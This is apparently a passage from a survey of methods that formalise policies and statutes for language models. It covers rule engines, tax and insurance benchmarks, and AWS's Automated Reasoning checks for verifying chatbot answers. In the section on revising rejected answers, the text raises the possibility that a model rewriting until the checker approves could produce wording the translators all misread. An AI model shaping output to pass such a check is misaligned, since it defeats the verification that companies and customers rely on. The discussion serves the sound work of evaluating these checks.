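### Predicates that need judgement

Some predicates are hard even for a careful human reader to apply. A broken leg is clearly a health reason for cancelling under the airline's policy, but it is less clear whether becoming too anxious to fly counts.

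Peer and Stabinger's system can send a claim to a person whenever its proof depends on a chosen predicate, such as whether someone is seriously injured. This catches injuries that the model wrongly recorded. But if the model fails to record a real injury, no proof uses that predicate, and the claimant may get a refusal that nobody has reviewed. The insurer would need to send refused claims to a person too.

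Another option is a proxy, such as a doctor's certificate dated before the flight. A program can check the date, but the rule then excludes a sick customer who never saw a doctor. Yu and colleagues' hand-written reference rules don't check at all whether the insurance covers the reason.

The third option is to have a model evaluate the predicates in the formal rule. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) compiles policies into programs that do this. Each predicate is a question with a fixed set of answers, and a small model picks one without writing out any reasoning. Ordinary code handles exact work such as counting words, and a Python program combines the results.

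One of their policies says that a support agent should connect a customer to a human if the customer has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times. The compiled program asks a model two questions:

- Did the user raise the same unresolved problem at least three times? The model reads the whole conversation.
- Does this reply connect the user with a human? The model reads only the agent's last message.

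The agent acted correctly if both answers are "yes" or both are "no", and the Python code makes that comparison.

The compiler starts with the whole policy as a single question and revises the program for up to eight rounds. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, traces each wrong result to a question or to the code and proposes a change. Other calls to the same model generate cases where the program might depart from the policy. A "teacher" call labels each case using the full policy, without access to the intended answer, and the case enters the training set only if the label matches that answer.

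Mazza and Levi tested the method on four tasks, each with 71 to 286 test cases. The small model in the table is GPT-5.4 nano, and GPT-5.5 ran at a high reasoning setting. The last row shows the overlap between the chosen and correct sets of items, and the other rows show accuracy.

| Task | Small model with the whole policy | Small model in a SCOPE program | GPT-5.5 with the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
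| Check another program's review of fitness messages | 60% | 85% | 94% |
| Judge whether an agent was right to involve a human | 56% | 82% | 89% |
| Judge whether a research plan is valid | 59% | 87% | 89% |
| Identify the dashboard items a user means | 38% | 78% | 82% |

The first column is a weak comparison because other automatic methods also improved the small model. AFlow, for example, reached 83% on the first task and 86% on the second, beating SCOPE on the second. A better small model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ran the same SCOPE programs without further training and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the second and fourth tasks.

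The programs were also more consistent. Over five runs of the dashboard task, two open models running the programs changed their answer at least once on 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 reading the whole policy. A rule that uses a model is therefore still not fully deterministic.

A consistent answer can still be wrong if the question doesn't match the policy. When counting a customer's requests, the policy on involving a human excludes any message that adds "new information that changes the situation". In one test conversation, a customer asks for a refund for a missing blender, then reports that the tracking page shows a signed delivery, and later asks again. The teacher excluded the second message because it turned a lost parcel into a disputed delivery. An early version of the program had narrowed the exception to information that changes the user's basic need or the underlying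 problem, so it counted three requests. Many readers would agree with the program's count, since the customer asked for a refund three times. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that a program's correctness depends on the teacher's reading of the policy.

### How much of the error comes from the facts

Few published studies separate errors in the facts from errors in the rules. SARA, a test of reasoning about US tax law, is well suited to separating them. It has nine sections of the tax code and 376 short cases about invented taxpayers. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* reports that SARA's hand-written Prolog versions of the statutes, facts and questions give the right answer in every case. An experimenter can therefore replace only the facts with a model's version, and any wrong answer must come from that replacement.

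*DeonticBench* (2026) includes SARA among its tasks and compares Prolog programs written by GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 with correct ones. On the hard cases, wrong facts were especially common in the tax tasks, while wrong rules were the main problem in housing and immigration law. A typical factual error is recording the wrong filing status for a taxpayer. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) gives the example of a provision that treats legally separated spouses as unmarried. If Alice is legally separated, a model that reads "Alice's husband" and records her as married would get her tax wrong even with the correct rate.

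The tax results probably understate the difficulty of writing rules. According to *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), SARA's creators edited the statutes to make them self-contained and unambiguous, which real policies rarely are.

Peer and Stabinger's results give a rough estimate of how much of the error in deciding travel insurance claims came from faulty rules. Their automatic system decided 72.9% of the claims correctly. They then corrected the formal rules by hand against the contract, without using the test claims, and accuracy rose to 87.2%. The corrections removed 14.2 of the 27.1 percentage points of error, or about half.

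Besides errors in fact entry, the other half may include undetected rule errors and mistakes in the answer key. But some of the improvement probably came from better fact entry, since a third of it came from rewriting ambiguous predicate definitions, which the model also uses to read claims.

Changing the model that reads the claims gives clearer evidence. With the corrected rules, accuracy ranged from 76.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 87.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rules and the prover were the same, so the 11-point difference comes from how the models entered the facts. Larger models weren't always better, since GPT-5 reached 84.7%, less than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models date from 2025 and the travel dataset contains only 130 claims, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

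### Missing facts

Often the text doesn't mention a fact at all. Suppose Alice's insurance also excludes illnesses that began before she bought it, and this time her brother is ill:

Relative(y, x) ∧ Sick(y) ∧ ¬Preexisting(y) → Covered(x)

Alice's letter doesn't mention when the illness began. Prolog and Datalog would treat Preexisting as false (a **closed-world** reading), so the insurer would pay. Under an **open-world** reading, as in LINC, the fact stays unknown, so the program can't prove that the insurance covers her.

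When Peer and Stabinger's system can't prove that Alice is covered, it reports "not covered", so she is refused because of something she didn't think to mention. A system with a third answer, "unknown", could ask her when the illness began. The prover also returns a counterexample, a situation that fits the facts but in which the insurance doesn't cover her. Here it would include a pre-existing illness. A claims officer could use the counterexample to decide what to ask, but might also mistake the pre-existing illness for a finding about Alice's brother.

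A gate **fails closed** if it refuses whenever a necessary fact is missing or unreadable. Sankar and colleagues' gate does this for every relevant part of a rule. Taken strictly, this means it would refuse to cancel a business-class ticket if the booking date were missing, even though business class alone is enough to allow the cancellation.

An agent can often recover from such a refusal by loading the missing record, though a person may not be able to supply it so easily. Failing closed is a reasonable default for a refund that the airline can still pay tomorrow, but an applicant for emergency food assistance could go hungry while waiting for a missing document.

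## Deciding cases with a rule engine instead of the model

Once a model has entered the facts of a case, it can decide the case itself or hand the facts to a rule engine. For a simple rule, the choice often makes little difference, because recent models apply simple rules well. Tax, benefits and insurance commonly have rules whose exceptions have their own exceptions, and these are harder for models to apply.

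### Working through a nested exception

Simpson and colleagues tested models on an invented statute about certifying spacecraft crew. An applicant needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence, unless the applicant is 60 or older. Orbital missions cancel that age exemption. However, anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. As a formula, an applicant passes this part of the statute exactly when

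(Hours ≥ 500 ∧ Licence) ∨ (Age ≥ 60 ∧ ¬Orbital) ∨ Hours ≥ 1000

Suppose a 62-year-old with 1,200 flight hours and no licence applies for an orbital mission. The engine fills in the facts:

| Route | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hours ≥ 500 ∧ Licence | true ∧ false | false |
| Age ≥ 60 ∧ ¬Orbital | true ∧ false | false |
| Hours ≥ 1000 | true | true |

The applicant passes because only one route has to be true. A reader who follows the statute in order could easily stop at the second line, where the orbital mission cancels the exemption, and reject the applicant.

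Models made similar mistakes in the tests, most often on the case of a 59-year-old with exactly 1,000 hours and no licence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs, apparently because they treated the 1,000-hour exemption as if it also depended on age. Opus also rejected a licensed 60-year-old with 999 hours who applied for an orbital mission. Neither exemption helps this applicant, but 999 hours and a licence already satisfy the basic requirement.

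An engineer can also write each exception as a separate rule with priority over the general one, as one coder did for computer programs in the Copyright Act. In *LOGicalThought* (2025), the line `\overrides(penguin_rule, bird_rule)` gives the penguin rule priority over the bird rule. If the legislature later adds an exception, the engineer can add a rule and a priority without rewriting one long formula.

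Other tests found that nested exceptions are hard for models. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tested 11 models on scenarios with 200 complex rules, where each answer needed only five of them. The models did especially badly on rules that depended on exceptions. In *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026), models had to identify the exceptions in a statute and link them to the right words. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 on provisions without exceptions, 0.18 on those with one level of exceptions, and 0.07 on those with exceptions to exceptions. The second test is also relevant to rule engines, because a model that drafts the rules has to find the same structure in the text.

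### The spacecraft results and their replication

Simpson and colleagues wrote 225 scenarios in four domains. Two cover UK citizenship law on knowledge of life in the UK (56 scenarios) and English language (43). The other two are the spacecraft statute (68) and a construction insurance policy (58). They tested eight models, though not every model in every domain. Each model received the full rules and the facts as labelled values, so it didn't have to interpret a letter.

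The strongest models made no mistakes on the citizenship rules. In March 2026 tests on the spacecraft statute, GPT-5.4 also got everything right, but Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 scenarios right (89.7%). Simpson and colleagues ran each of the seven failed scenarios ten times, and Opus failed all 70 attempts. In every failure, it rejected someone who qualified. Opus would probably make fewer errors on ordinary applications, because 20 of the 68 scenarios were written to be difficult after earlier tests had shown where models fail.

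Simpson and colleagues then tried a revised prompt, which warned Opus about chains of exceptions and told it to evaluate each exemption independently. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but Opus also approved 20 applicants who didn't qualify, including some with 499 flight hours or an expired medical certificate. Its accuracy fell to 64.7%. GPT-5.4 made one mistake with the same prompt. They tested only this one revision in full, so another might have worked better.

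In April they repeated some of the tests under the same model names, with 16 more construction scenarios:

| Domain and model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft, Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Spacecraft, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| Construction, GPT-5.4 | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
| Construction, GPT-4.1-mini | 46 of 58 | 65 of 74 |

The newer Claude Opus 4.7 got everything right in both domains. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the companies changed their models without announcing it. Chance can't plausibly explain why Opus 4.6 improved after failing the same scenarios 70 times, but a change in the test software might. An earlier version of the paper reported a score of 27% for GPT-5.3 on one set of questions because the software had cut off some of its answers. The corrected score was 64%. The researchers also withdrew a finding about GPT-5.4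 that they couldn't reproduce.

They then wrote 20 harder construction scenarios. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right when set to reason briefly before answering, and 19 at its default setting. Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Opus 4.7 got 18. All three imperfect runs approved the same claim, on a £200 million project. The policy has special cover for large projects, but this claim fails an earlier condition, so that cover doesn't apply. No construction-insurance professional has checked the expected answers, so the models' reading could be defensible.

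The engine scored 100% on all 225 scenarios, but its own rules define the correct answers, so only a software bug could have made it fail. Its score therefore isn't evidence that it applies the law better than the models do. The models' scores show how often they departed from one set of rules. Testing whether an engine improves decisions would require correct answers set independently of its rules. All three authors work for Aethis, the engine's vendor.

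### The test on 949 LegalBench cases

*LegalBench* (2023) is a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. Simpson and colleagues used nine of its tasks, with 949 cases. Aethis ran the test itself but didn't write the questions or the answers.

The cases are ordinary text, which the engine can't process, so a model, Sonnet 4.6, extracted the facts relevant to each rule and the engine combined them. Under the US hearsay rule, for instance, evidence is hearsay if it is a statement made out of court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The comparison models read the same text and answered the whole question themselves.

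Simpson and colleagues chose three of the tasks because their rules have several parts, which suits the engine. They picked the other six at random. The numbers of correct answers were:

| System | Three chosen tasks (99 cases) | Six random tasks (850 cases) | All 949 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with the engine | 96 (97.0%) | 804 (94.6%) | 900 (94.8%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 75 (75.8%) | 796 (93.6%) | 871 (91.8%) |
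| Opus 4.7 alone | 88 (88.9%) | 791 (93.1%) | 879 (92.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89 (89.9%) | 506 (59.5%) | 595 (62.7%) |

GPT-5.4's low total is mostly due to the prompt. When the prompt included LegalBench's standard examples, the model answered "yes" to almost every question on some tasks. On one of these tasks, removing the examples raised its score from 83 to 143 out of 154, while the engine scored 150.

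The comparison with the Claude models is more informative. Over all nine tasks, the engine's lead is larger than chance would normally produce. On the six random tasks alone, the lead is about one percentage point, which chance could explain (p = 0.24 against Sonnet and 0.053 against Opus). Most of the lead over Sonnet therefore comes from 99 cases in tasks chosen to suit the engine, and the researchers had seen those cases while adjusting the hints they gave the system. For the random tasks, they adjusted the hints on half the cases and tested on the other half. The models working alone had no such tuning, which could account for a one-point gap.

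The engine also helped a stronger model less on the hearsay task. It raised Sonnet's accuracy from 76.6% to 90.4%, but Opus 4.7's only from 83.0% to 86.2% (three more cases out of 94). On a personal jurisdiction task, it raised both models' accuracy from 92% to 98%. These results support using an engine for rules with several parts. They provide little evidence about three-level exceptions, because the tasks mostly involve combining conditions or classifying single clauses.

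### Tax cases: accuracy, unanswered cases and cost

An engine can also decline to answer when a program fails to run. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme estimated the benefit of declining on the 100 SARA cases that ask how much tax someone owes.

The study compared three methods. In the first, a model calculated the tax directly. In the second, it wrote the rules and facts as a Prolog program. In the third, it wrote only the facts, for use with SARA's hand-written rules, and was given five similar cases that people had already translated.

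They charged each system for its mistakes. An overpayment costs the amount overpaid. An underpayment costs 20% of the shortfall if it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the tax owed, and nothing otherwise. An unanswered case costs $270, the average amount an American spends on filing a tax return. The results were:

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
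| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5, rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5, facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| o3, facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 |

When GPT-5 also had to write the rules, it got fewer cases right than when it answered directly, but it cost less because it made fewer wrong calculations. With hand-written rules, it did better on both measures. Its five unanswered cases account for $13.50 of the $16, so the nine wrong answers cost very little under this formula.

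Requiring two attempts to agree didn't help GPT-5. Wrong answers fell from nine to six, but unanswered cases rose to ten and the cost rose to $29. The formula had assigned no cost to the wrong answers this removed. With the older GPT-4.1, the researchers accepted an answer only when a direct calculation matched the result from the hand-written rules. This left no wrong answers, but 53 of the 100 cases went unanswered.

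The costs do not include translating the tax code and the example cases by hand. That work could be worthwhile for a tax agency with millions of returns, but not for a small company that revises its policy every month.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Reasoners or Translators?* with newer models and SARA's hand-written rules. All 12 models did better with Prolog when they had to calculate an amount. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 81% to 88%, and GPT-5.2 from 73% to 88%. But on yes-or-no questions, all 12 did worse with Prolog, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 95% to 87%. Many of these questions need little calculation, so the engine helps less, and a mistake in entering the facts can still make the answer wrong.

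Kordjamshidi and colleagues suspected that models had seen SARA during training, so they changed the numbers in the rules and the cases. On yes-or-no questions about amounts, Gemini 3 Pro's direct accuracy fell from 99% to 75%, while its accuracy with Prolog stayed at 98%. They attribute such drops to memorisation, but the new questions may also be harder, since the false statements are only 1% to 5% away from the correct amount. The correct answers also come from the same altered Prolog rules that the combined system uses, so any mismatch between those rules and the altered text would lower only the direct method's score. When the questions asked for the amount instead of a yes or no, the changes lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by about as much with Prolog (88% to 81%) as without it (81% to 73%).

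When models have to write the rules for each case, the best method depends on the subject. On the hard airline baggage cases in *DeonticBench*, o3 calculated 91% of the fees correctly when it wrote Prolog after seeing worked examples, 19% when it wrote Prolog without them, and 38% when it answered directly. On immigration appeals, which involve weighing several factors, GPT-5.1 did better answering directly. Each hard set has at most 80 cases, so many of the smaller differences are uncertain.

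### Insurance claims

Peer and Stabinger compared their insurance system with Gemini 2.5 Flash deciding claims directly. Even before anyone corrected its rules, the system did better on travel claims (72.9% against 65.9%). The two were almost equal on electronics claims (74.0% for the system and 73.1% for Gemini), and Gemini did better on dental claims (91.5% against 88.6%).

With the hand-corrected travel rules, the system scored 87.2%, more than ten points above the best model working alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 76.5%. But people had improved the system by correcting its rules, and the models received no similar help. Peer and Stabinger also work for a company, Otera, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the claims are private.

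*Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (Kant, Nabi and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study that tested seven models on nine claims under a simplified hospital insurance policy. Five of the models answered seven claims correctly in every trial. One claim they all missed concerned an off-duty police officer whose son bit him. The policy excludes injuries that arise from police service, but the models applied the exclusion to any injury to a police officer.

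When the models had to write the policy and the claims in Prolog without guidance, most did worse. GPT-4o fell from 78% to 60%. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes joined the exclusions with "and" instead of "or", so they applied only if a claimant was both over the age limit and injured in an excluded activity.

Kant and colleagues then gave the models a list of the facts that a claim could contain. With this list, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini wrote rules that decided all nine claims correctly in every trial. However, people had already written the claims in Prolog, so the models no longer had to work out whether the bite arose from police service. On two longer sections of a real health plan, covering fertility treatment, o1's rules decided 95% and 87% of test claims correctly, and GPT-4o's decided 56% and 37%. Newer models would probably write better rules.

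### Whether stability matters when the model is just as accurate

GPT-5.4 scored perfectly on the spacecraft statute, so an engine could not be more accurate on those 68 scenarios. Simpson and colleagues argue that an engine is still preferable because it will keep giving the same answers. A regulator can approve a set of rules and know that decisions will change only when someone edits them. If a provider changes a model after an agency has approved it, the test results might no longer apply. Sonnet 4.6's small decline on the spacecraft test shows that such a change may not improve the model.

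An agency can get part of this benefit without an engine by using a fixed version of a model and rerunning a set of test cases before it accepts any update. The replication doesn't show that this would fail, because it used general model names, which a provider can point to a new version. A provider can still withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3 between the March and April tests. An agency can avoid that problem by running a downloadable model on its own computers.

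Even a fixed model can change its answer when the same applicant words a letter differently, and regression tests cover only the cases someone has included. Once a rule engine has the facts, the wording no longer affects its decision. But if a model extracts those facts from letters, they can change whenever the model changes, so an agency that uses a rule engine for written applications also needs a fixed model version and regression tests. The engine's stability is most useful when the facts come from a form or a database.

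### Two hundred scattered errors and one wrong rule

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 applications. A model gets 200 of them wrong, with no obvious pattern to the mistakes. A rule engine also gets 200 wrong, because one of its rules is incorrect and gives the wrong result for all 200 applications it governs.

A reviewer checking applications at random is equally likely to find a first mistake in either system. If the reviewer knows the policy and checks 100 applications, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

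The systems differ in how the agency can correct that mistake once the reviewer has found it. With the engine, the agency can find the rule that produced the mistake, fix it and rerun all 10,000 applications in seconds. It can then compare the old and new results to list the 200 people affected. Checking their files by hand takes 50 hours, at 15 minutes each.

Finding one of the model's mistakes does little to help the agency find the other 199. Checking every file would take 2,500 hours. A second model could narrow the search by flagging cases where the two disagree, but it would miss any mistakes they share. Changing the prompt might correct some decisions and make others wrong, as it did for Opus, so the agency would have to test the new prompt on the whole range of cases.

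However, the wrong rule can be harder to recognise. If the reviewer misreads the policy the same way the rule's writer did, all 200 wrong decisions will look correct, and a larger sample won't help. The reviewer would probably notice a scattered mistake, such as a rejection for too few hours when the record shows enough.

The wrong rule also puts all the harm on one group. If it omits the 1,000-hour exemption, the engine rejects every experienced pilot who depends on that exemption and will reject them again if they reapply. An applicant rejected because of a random error has a good chance of being accepted the second time.

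Real model errors sometimes repeat, though. Opus rejected the same seven qualified applicants in all 70 attempts, so reapplying would not have helped them. The agency would have had a repeated error, as with a wrong rule, but no rule to correct or to use to find everyone else affected.

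## Checking a model's answers with a logic solver

A rule engine makes the decision in place of the model. A company can instead let the model answer in its own words, then check the answer before the customer reads it. This check can catch mistakes that a gate can't, such as wrongly telling a customer that nothing can be done.

The main commercial example is Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers within Bedrock, its service for running language models. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes and tests ARc. It is a revised version of a paper by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025).

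### The policy model and the answer verifier

The first stage runs once for each policy. Software splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and quantifier-free SMT rules. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines the rules into a "policy model". A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, which is a lot for anyone to review. Users can read the rules in simple English generated from fixed templates, or write test questions with the verdicts they expect.

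The second stage runs for every answer. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises P, which are the facts of the case, and a conclusion C, which is what the answer claims. A solver then compares the translations. A claim's agreement score is the share of translations that imply P → C without contradicting P. By default, all three must agree before ARc tests the claim against the policy model M.

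Suppose a company grants parental leave to all full-time employees with more than 12 months' service, and to no one else. The examples below are adapted from An and colleagues and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*.

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M contradicts P | "You work full-time and also part-time, so you can take leave." |
| Invalid | M and P contradict C | "You have three months' service, so you can take leave." |
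| Valid | C follows from M and P | "You work full-time and have 18 months' service, so you can take leave." |
| Satisfiable | M and P allow both C and ¬C | "You have 18 months' service, so you can take leave." |
| Ambiguous | Too few translations agree | "They can take leave," with no sign of who "they" are |
| Not translatable | M has no variables for the text | "It will rain tomorrow." |

ARc tests for "impossible" before "valid" because contradictory premises imply every conclusion. Otherwise, it could label any answer about someone who works both full-time and part-time "valid".

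AWS recommends writing most rules in "if-then" form. As with the airline's cancellation clause, someone has to add the "only if". Otherwise, the checker would label a promise of leave after three months "satisfiable" instead of "invalid".

### A park ticket for $35.40

An and colleagues demonstrate ARc on the pricing rules of an invented park. Regular admission is $50, and the low-season price is 75% of that. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission fee with credits, which are worth $1 each and cost $0.60 in packs of five. Using credits limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

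A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers that it isn't.

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Visitor's spending before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 ($23.125 in cash, $9 for credits) |
| Spending with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

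The senior can therefore afford admission, with six cents left over. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 judged the chatbot's answer correct because they assumed the smaller discount would make credits more expensive and didn't calculate the price. Both models are old, and a current one would probably find the cheaper ticket.

ARc returned "satisfiable", with one scenario in which the senior buys 15 credits and gets in, and another in which the senior buys none and can't. In ordinary English the chatbot's answer is wrong, because the senior has a way to get in. But the translation doesn't specify the number of credits, so ARc would return "invalid" only if the senior got in no matter how many they bought.

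The verdict also depends on interpreting the policy to tax the $32.125 that the senior spends. If the tax applied to the $38.125 admission fee instead, a visit with 15 credits would cost about $35.94, and the chatbot's answer would be correct.

### Results on 563 answers

An and colleagues tested ARc on ConditionalQA, a dataset of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They took 377 correct answers and added 186 that a checker shouldn't approve, mostly by removing a condition, reversing an answer or combining contradictory ones. They ran each of the 563 items three times, for 1,689 decisions, using policy models that nobody had corrected.

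Their main measure is soundness, the share of all decisions that are not false approvals. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker approves, and precision is the share of approvals that are right. The judges in the table are language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the single-judge case) that read the policy document and the answer, then choose a verdict.

| System | Correct approvals | False approvals | Soundness | Recall | Precision |
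|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 94.4% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% | 93.2% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 92.2% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 98.7% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 98.0% | 18.6% | 86.4% |
| Three judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 92.4% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 92.7% |

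Only ARc and LINC reached the target of 99% soundness. ARc produced usable formalisations much more reliably than the two systems from 2023, failing in five of the 1,689 decisions, compared with 696 for LINC and 1,149 for Logic-LM.

The comparison with the judges is less favourable. A program that refused every answer would score 100% on soundness, and one that approved every answer would score 67%, because two-thirds of the answers are correct. If a company used the judge with extended thinking and discarded 73% of its approvals at random, about 166 correct approvals and 13 false ones would remain. Soundness would then be 99.2%, close to ARc's result, without any logical checking.

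Random refusals don't affect precision, and ARc's precision is only slightly higher than this judge's (94.4% versus 92.7%). ARc made only ten false approvals, so chance could easily explain the gap. When ARc used a single translation, its recall, soundness and precision were all close to those of the three judges.

Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is correct. If 99% of a chatbot's answers are correct, a checker that approves everything has 99% soundness. A company therefore can't assume that ARc's 99.4% soundness will apply to its own chatbot.

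### What a refusal costs

An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can score well on soundness by refusing often, so they also report recall. They chose soundness because their customers, who run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely any one request is to get a wrong approval. They don't consider a refusal a failure, because software can revise the answer or pass the question to an employee. Wrongly telling someone that they qualify for a 0% interest rate does real harm.

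This argument depends on how much more harmful a false approval is than a needless refusal. The judge with extended thinking approved 453 more correct answers than ARc and 39 more wrong ones. ARc is therefore the better choice if a false approval is more than about 12 times as harmful, which seems likely for a promised loan rate. But ARc made one false approval for every 17 correct ones, so if a false approval is more than 17 times as harmful, the company would do better to send every question to an employee. These ratios are rough because they are based on ten false approvals and uncorrected rules.

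AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses", but in the benchmark, ARc approved 14.9% of the correct responses and had an overall accuracy of 42.4%. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other answers a model generates, had the highest accuracy at 83.8%, but wrongly approved 118 responses.

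*PL-Guard* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff from using probabilistic rules to check whether a model has complied with an unsafe request. The rule-based check let through 0.5% of unsafe answers, against 6.0% for a model acting as judge, but it counted 14.4% of cases as wrongly refused, against 5.2% for the judge.

### How much the three translations help

Requiring all three translations to agree reduced ARc's false approvals from 27 to 10, but also reduced its correct approvals from 317 to 169. Discarding the same number of approvals at random would have left about 14 false ones, so requiring agreement was somewhat better than chance at removing errors.

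It can't remove a misreading that all three models share. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, examined 950 translations by language models and found 260 that gave the same solver verdict as a reference translation without being equivalent to it. When translations were ranked by agreement among five samples, an equivalent translation ranked above one of these 260 about 86% of the time. Using different formal languages may make shared errors rarer. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), which concerns descriptions of computer code, doing so lowered the measured rate of shared errors from 25.2% to 21.9% on one benchmark and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another.

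### Correcting an airline's refund rules

In a small case study, An and colleagues had people correct the rules that ARc had extracted from Ryanair's refund policy. The researchers tested both versions on 62 statements and question-answer pairs. With the corrected rules, ARc approved 20 of the 44 correct answers, up from 11 (a rise in recall from 25% to 45.5%), and its false approvals fell from two to none.

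This took several person-hours, partly because the policy was unclear. Passengers may get a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours, but the policy doesn't specify whether those who took the delayed flight can still claim one. It also leaves open what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. Someone at the airline has to decide both points, because a model can't settle them by translating the policy more carefully.

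Another problem came from an exception in a different section. The policy begins by denying refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and later lists special circumstances in which they can get one. The extracted rules included

Operated ∧ ¬Travelled → ¬Refund
DeniedBoarding → Refund

A passenger whom the airline denied boarding satisfies both conditions, so the rules both require and forbid a refund. When the chatbot correctly told such a passenger that a refund was due, ARc returned "impossible" and named the two rules. It would have done the same if the chatbot had wrongly denied the refund, because the premises already contradict each other. An engineer can remove the contradiction by adding ¬DeniedBoarding to the first rule's condition.

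Here the solver found a translation error without having the correct formula, because the error made two rules conflict. If the model had overlooked the later section completely, there would have been no conflict, and ARc would have marked the correct answer invalid.

Recall improved a lot for a few hours' work, but the evidence is limited. The people correcting the rules had already run some of the 62 tests, and only about a third were new. ARc should have refused only 18 of the 62 answers. It approved none of those 18, but its true error rate on such answers could still be as high as 15%.

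In June 2026, AWS added automated help with these corrections (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). One of the new workflows improves a policy using the customer's own test questions. This should save time, but the software still can't determine whether Ryanair wants to refund passengers who flew five hours late.

### Revising answers that fail

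When ARc rejects an answer, it can return the rules involved or, if the result is "satisfiable", one scenario in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong. A language model can use this feedback to rewrite the answer. If the chatbot told an employee with 18 months' service that they can take parental leave, the employee would work full-time in one scenario but not in the other, and the model could add that condition to its answer.

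An and colleagues tested this rewriting process on policies from six businesses, after people helped correct the rules. The share of answers that ARc classified as valid rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds of rewriting. Within five rounds, 83% of the initially invalid answers became valid, as did 69% of the satisfiable ones, 25% of the ambiguous ones and none of the impossible ones. Rewriting an answer rarely helps when the policy model has two overlapping variables or two contradictory rules.

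On ConditionalQA, with uncorrected rules, the valid share rose only from 10.5% to 19.2% in three rounds and to 23.6% after ten. The better result therefore probably depends on the corrected rules, although the questions also differed.

Both tests used ARc's own verdict to determine whether the revised answer was valid. A model that keeps rewriting until the checker approves might produce wording that the three translators misread in the same way. The 14 ConditionalQA questions that people had labelled as unanswerable from the source documents provide a partial check. After up to ten rounds, ARc had approved an answer to one of them. When three judges supplied the feedback and the verdicts instead, they approved answers to nine. ARc approved fewer answers than the judges overall, but its approval rate on these 14 questions was also well below its own average.

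### Limits in use

Three translations take time and money. An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds per check, and AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* says that more variables increase the delay. ARc can check only complete responses, so a chatbot can't display its reply word by word while the check runs. ARc currently works only in US English.

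ARc also only returns a verdict, and the company's own software has to decide whether to send the answer. AWS recommends sending valid answers and keeping the supporting rules for audit. But "valid" applies only to the parts of the text that the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, ARc may return "valid". It will probably list the word "fake" among the parts it couldn't translate, so the company's software needs to check that list too.

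The premises can be false as well. If the airline customer falsely claims to have booked this morning, ARc could mark a promised refund as valid, because it takes the booking time from the conversation. The company can prevent this by including the database record in the text that ARc checks.

An and colleagues name further difficulties, such as numerical tables, cross-references, unclear pronouns and unwritten assumptions. They also warn that mechanical alterations to answers for a test may not resemble the errors chatbots make.

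### Checking a model's written reasoning

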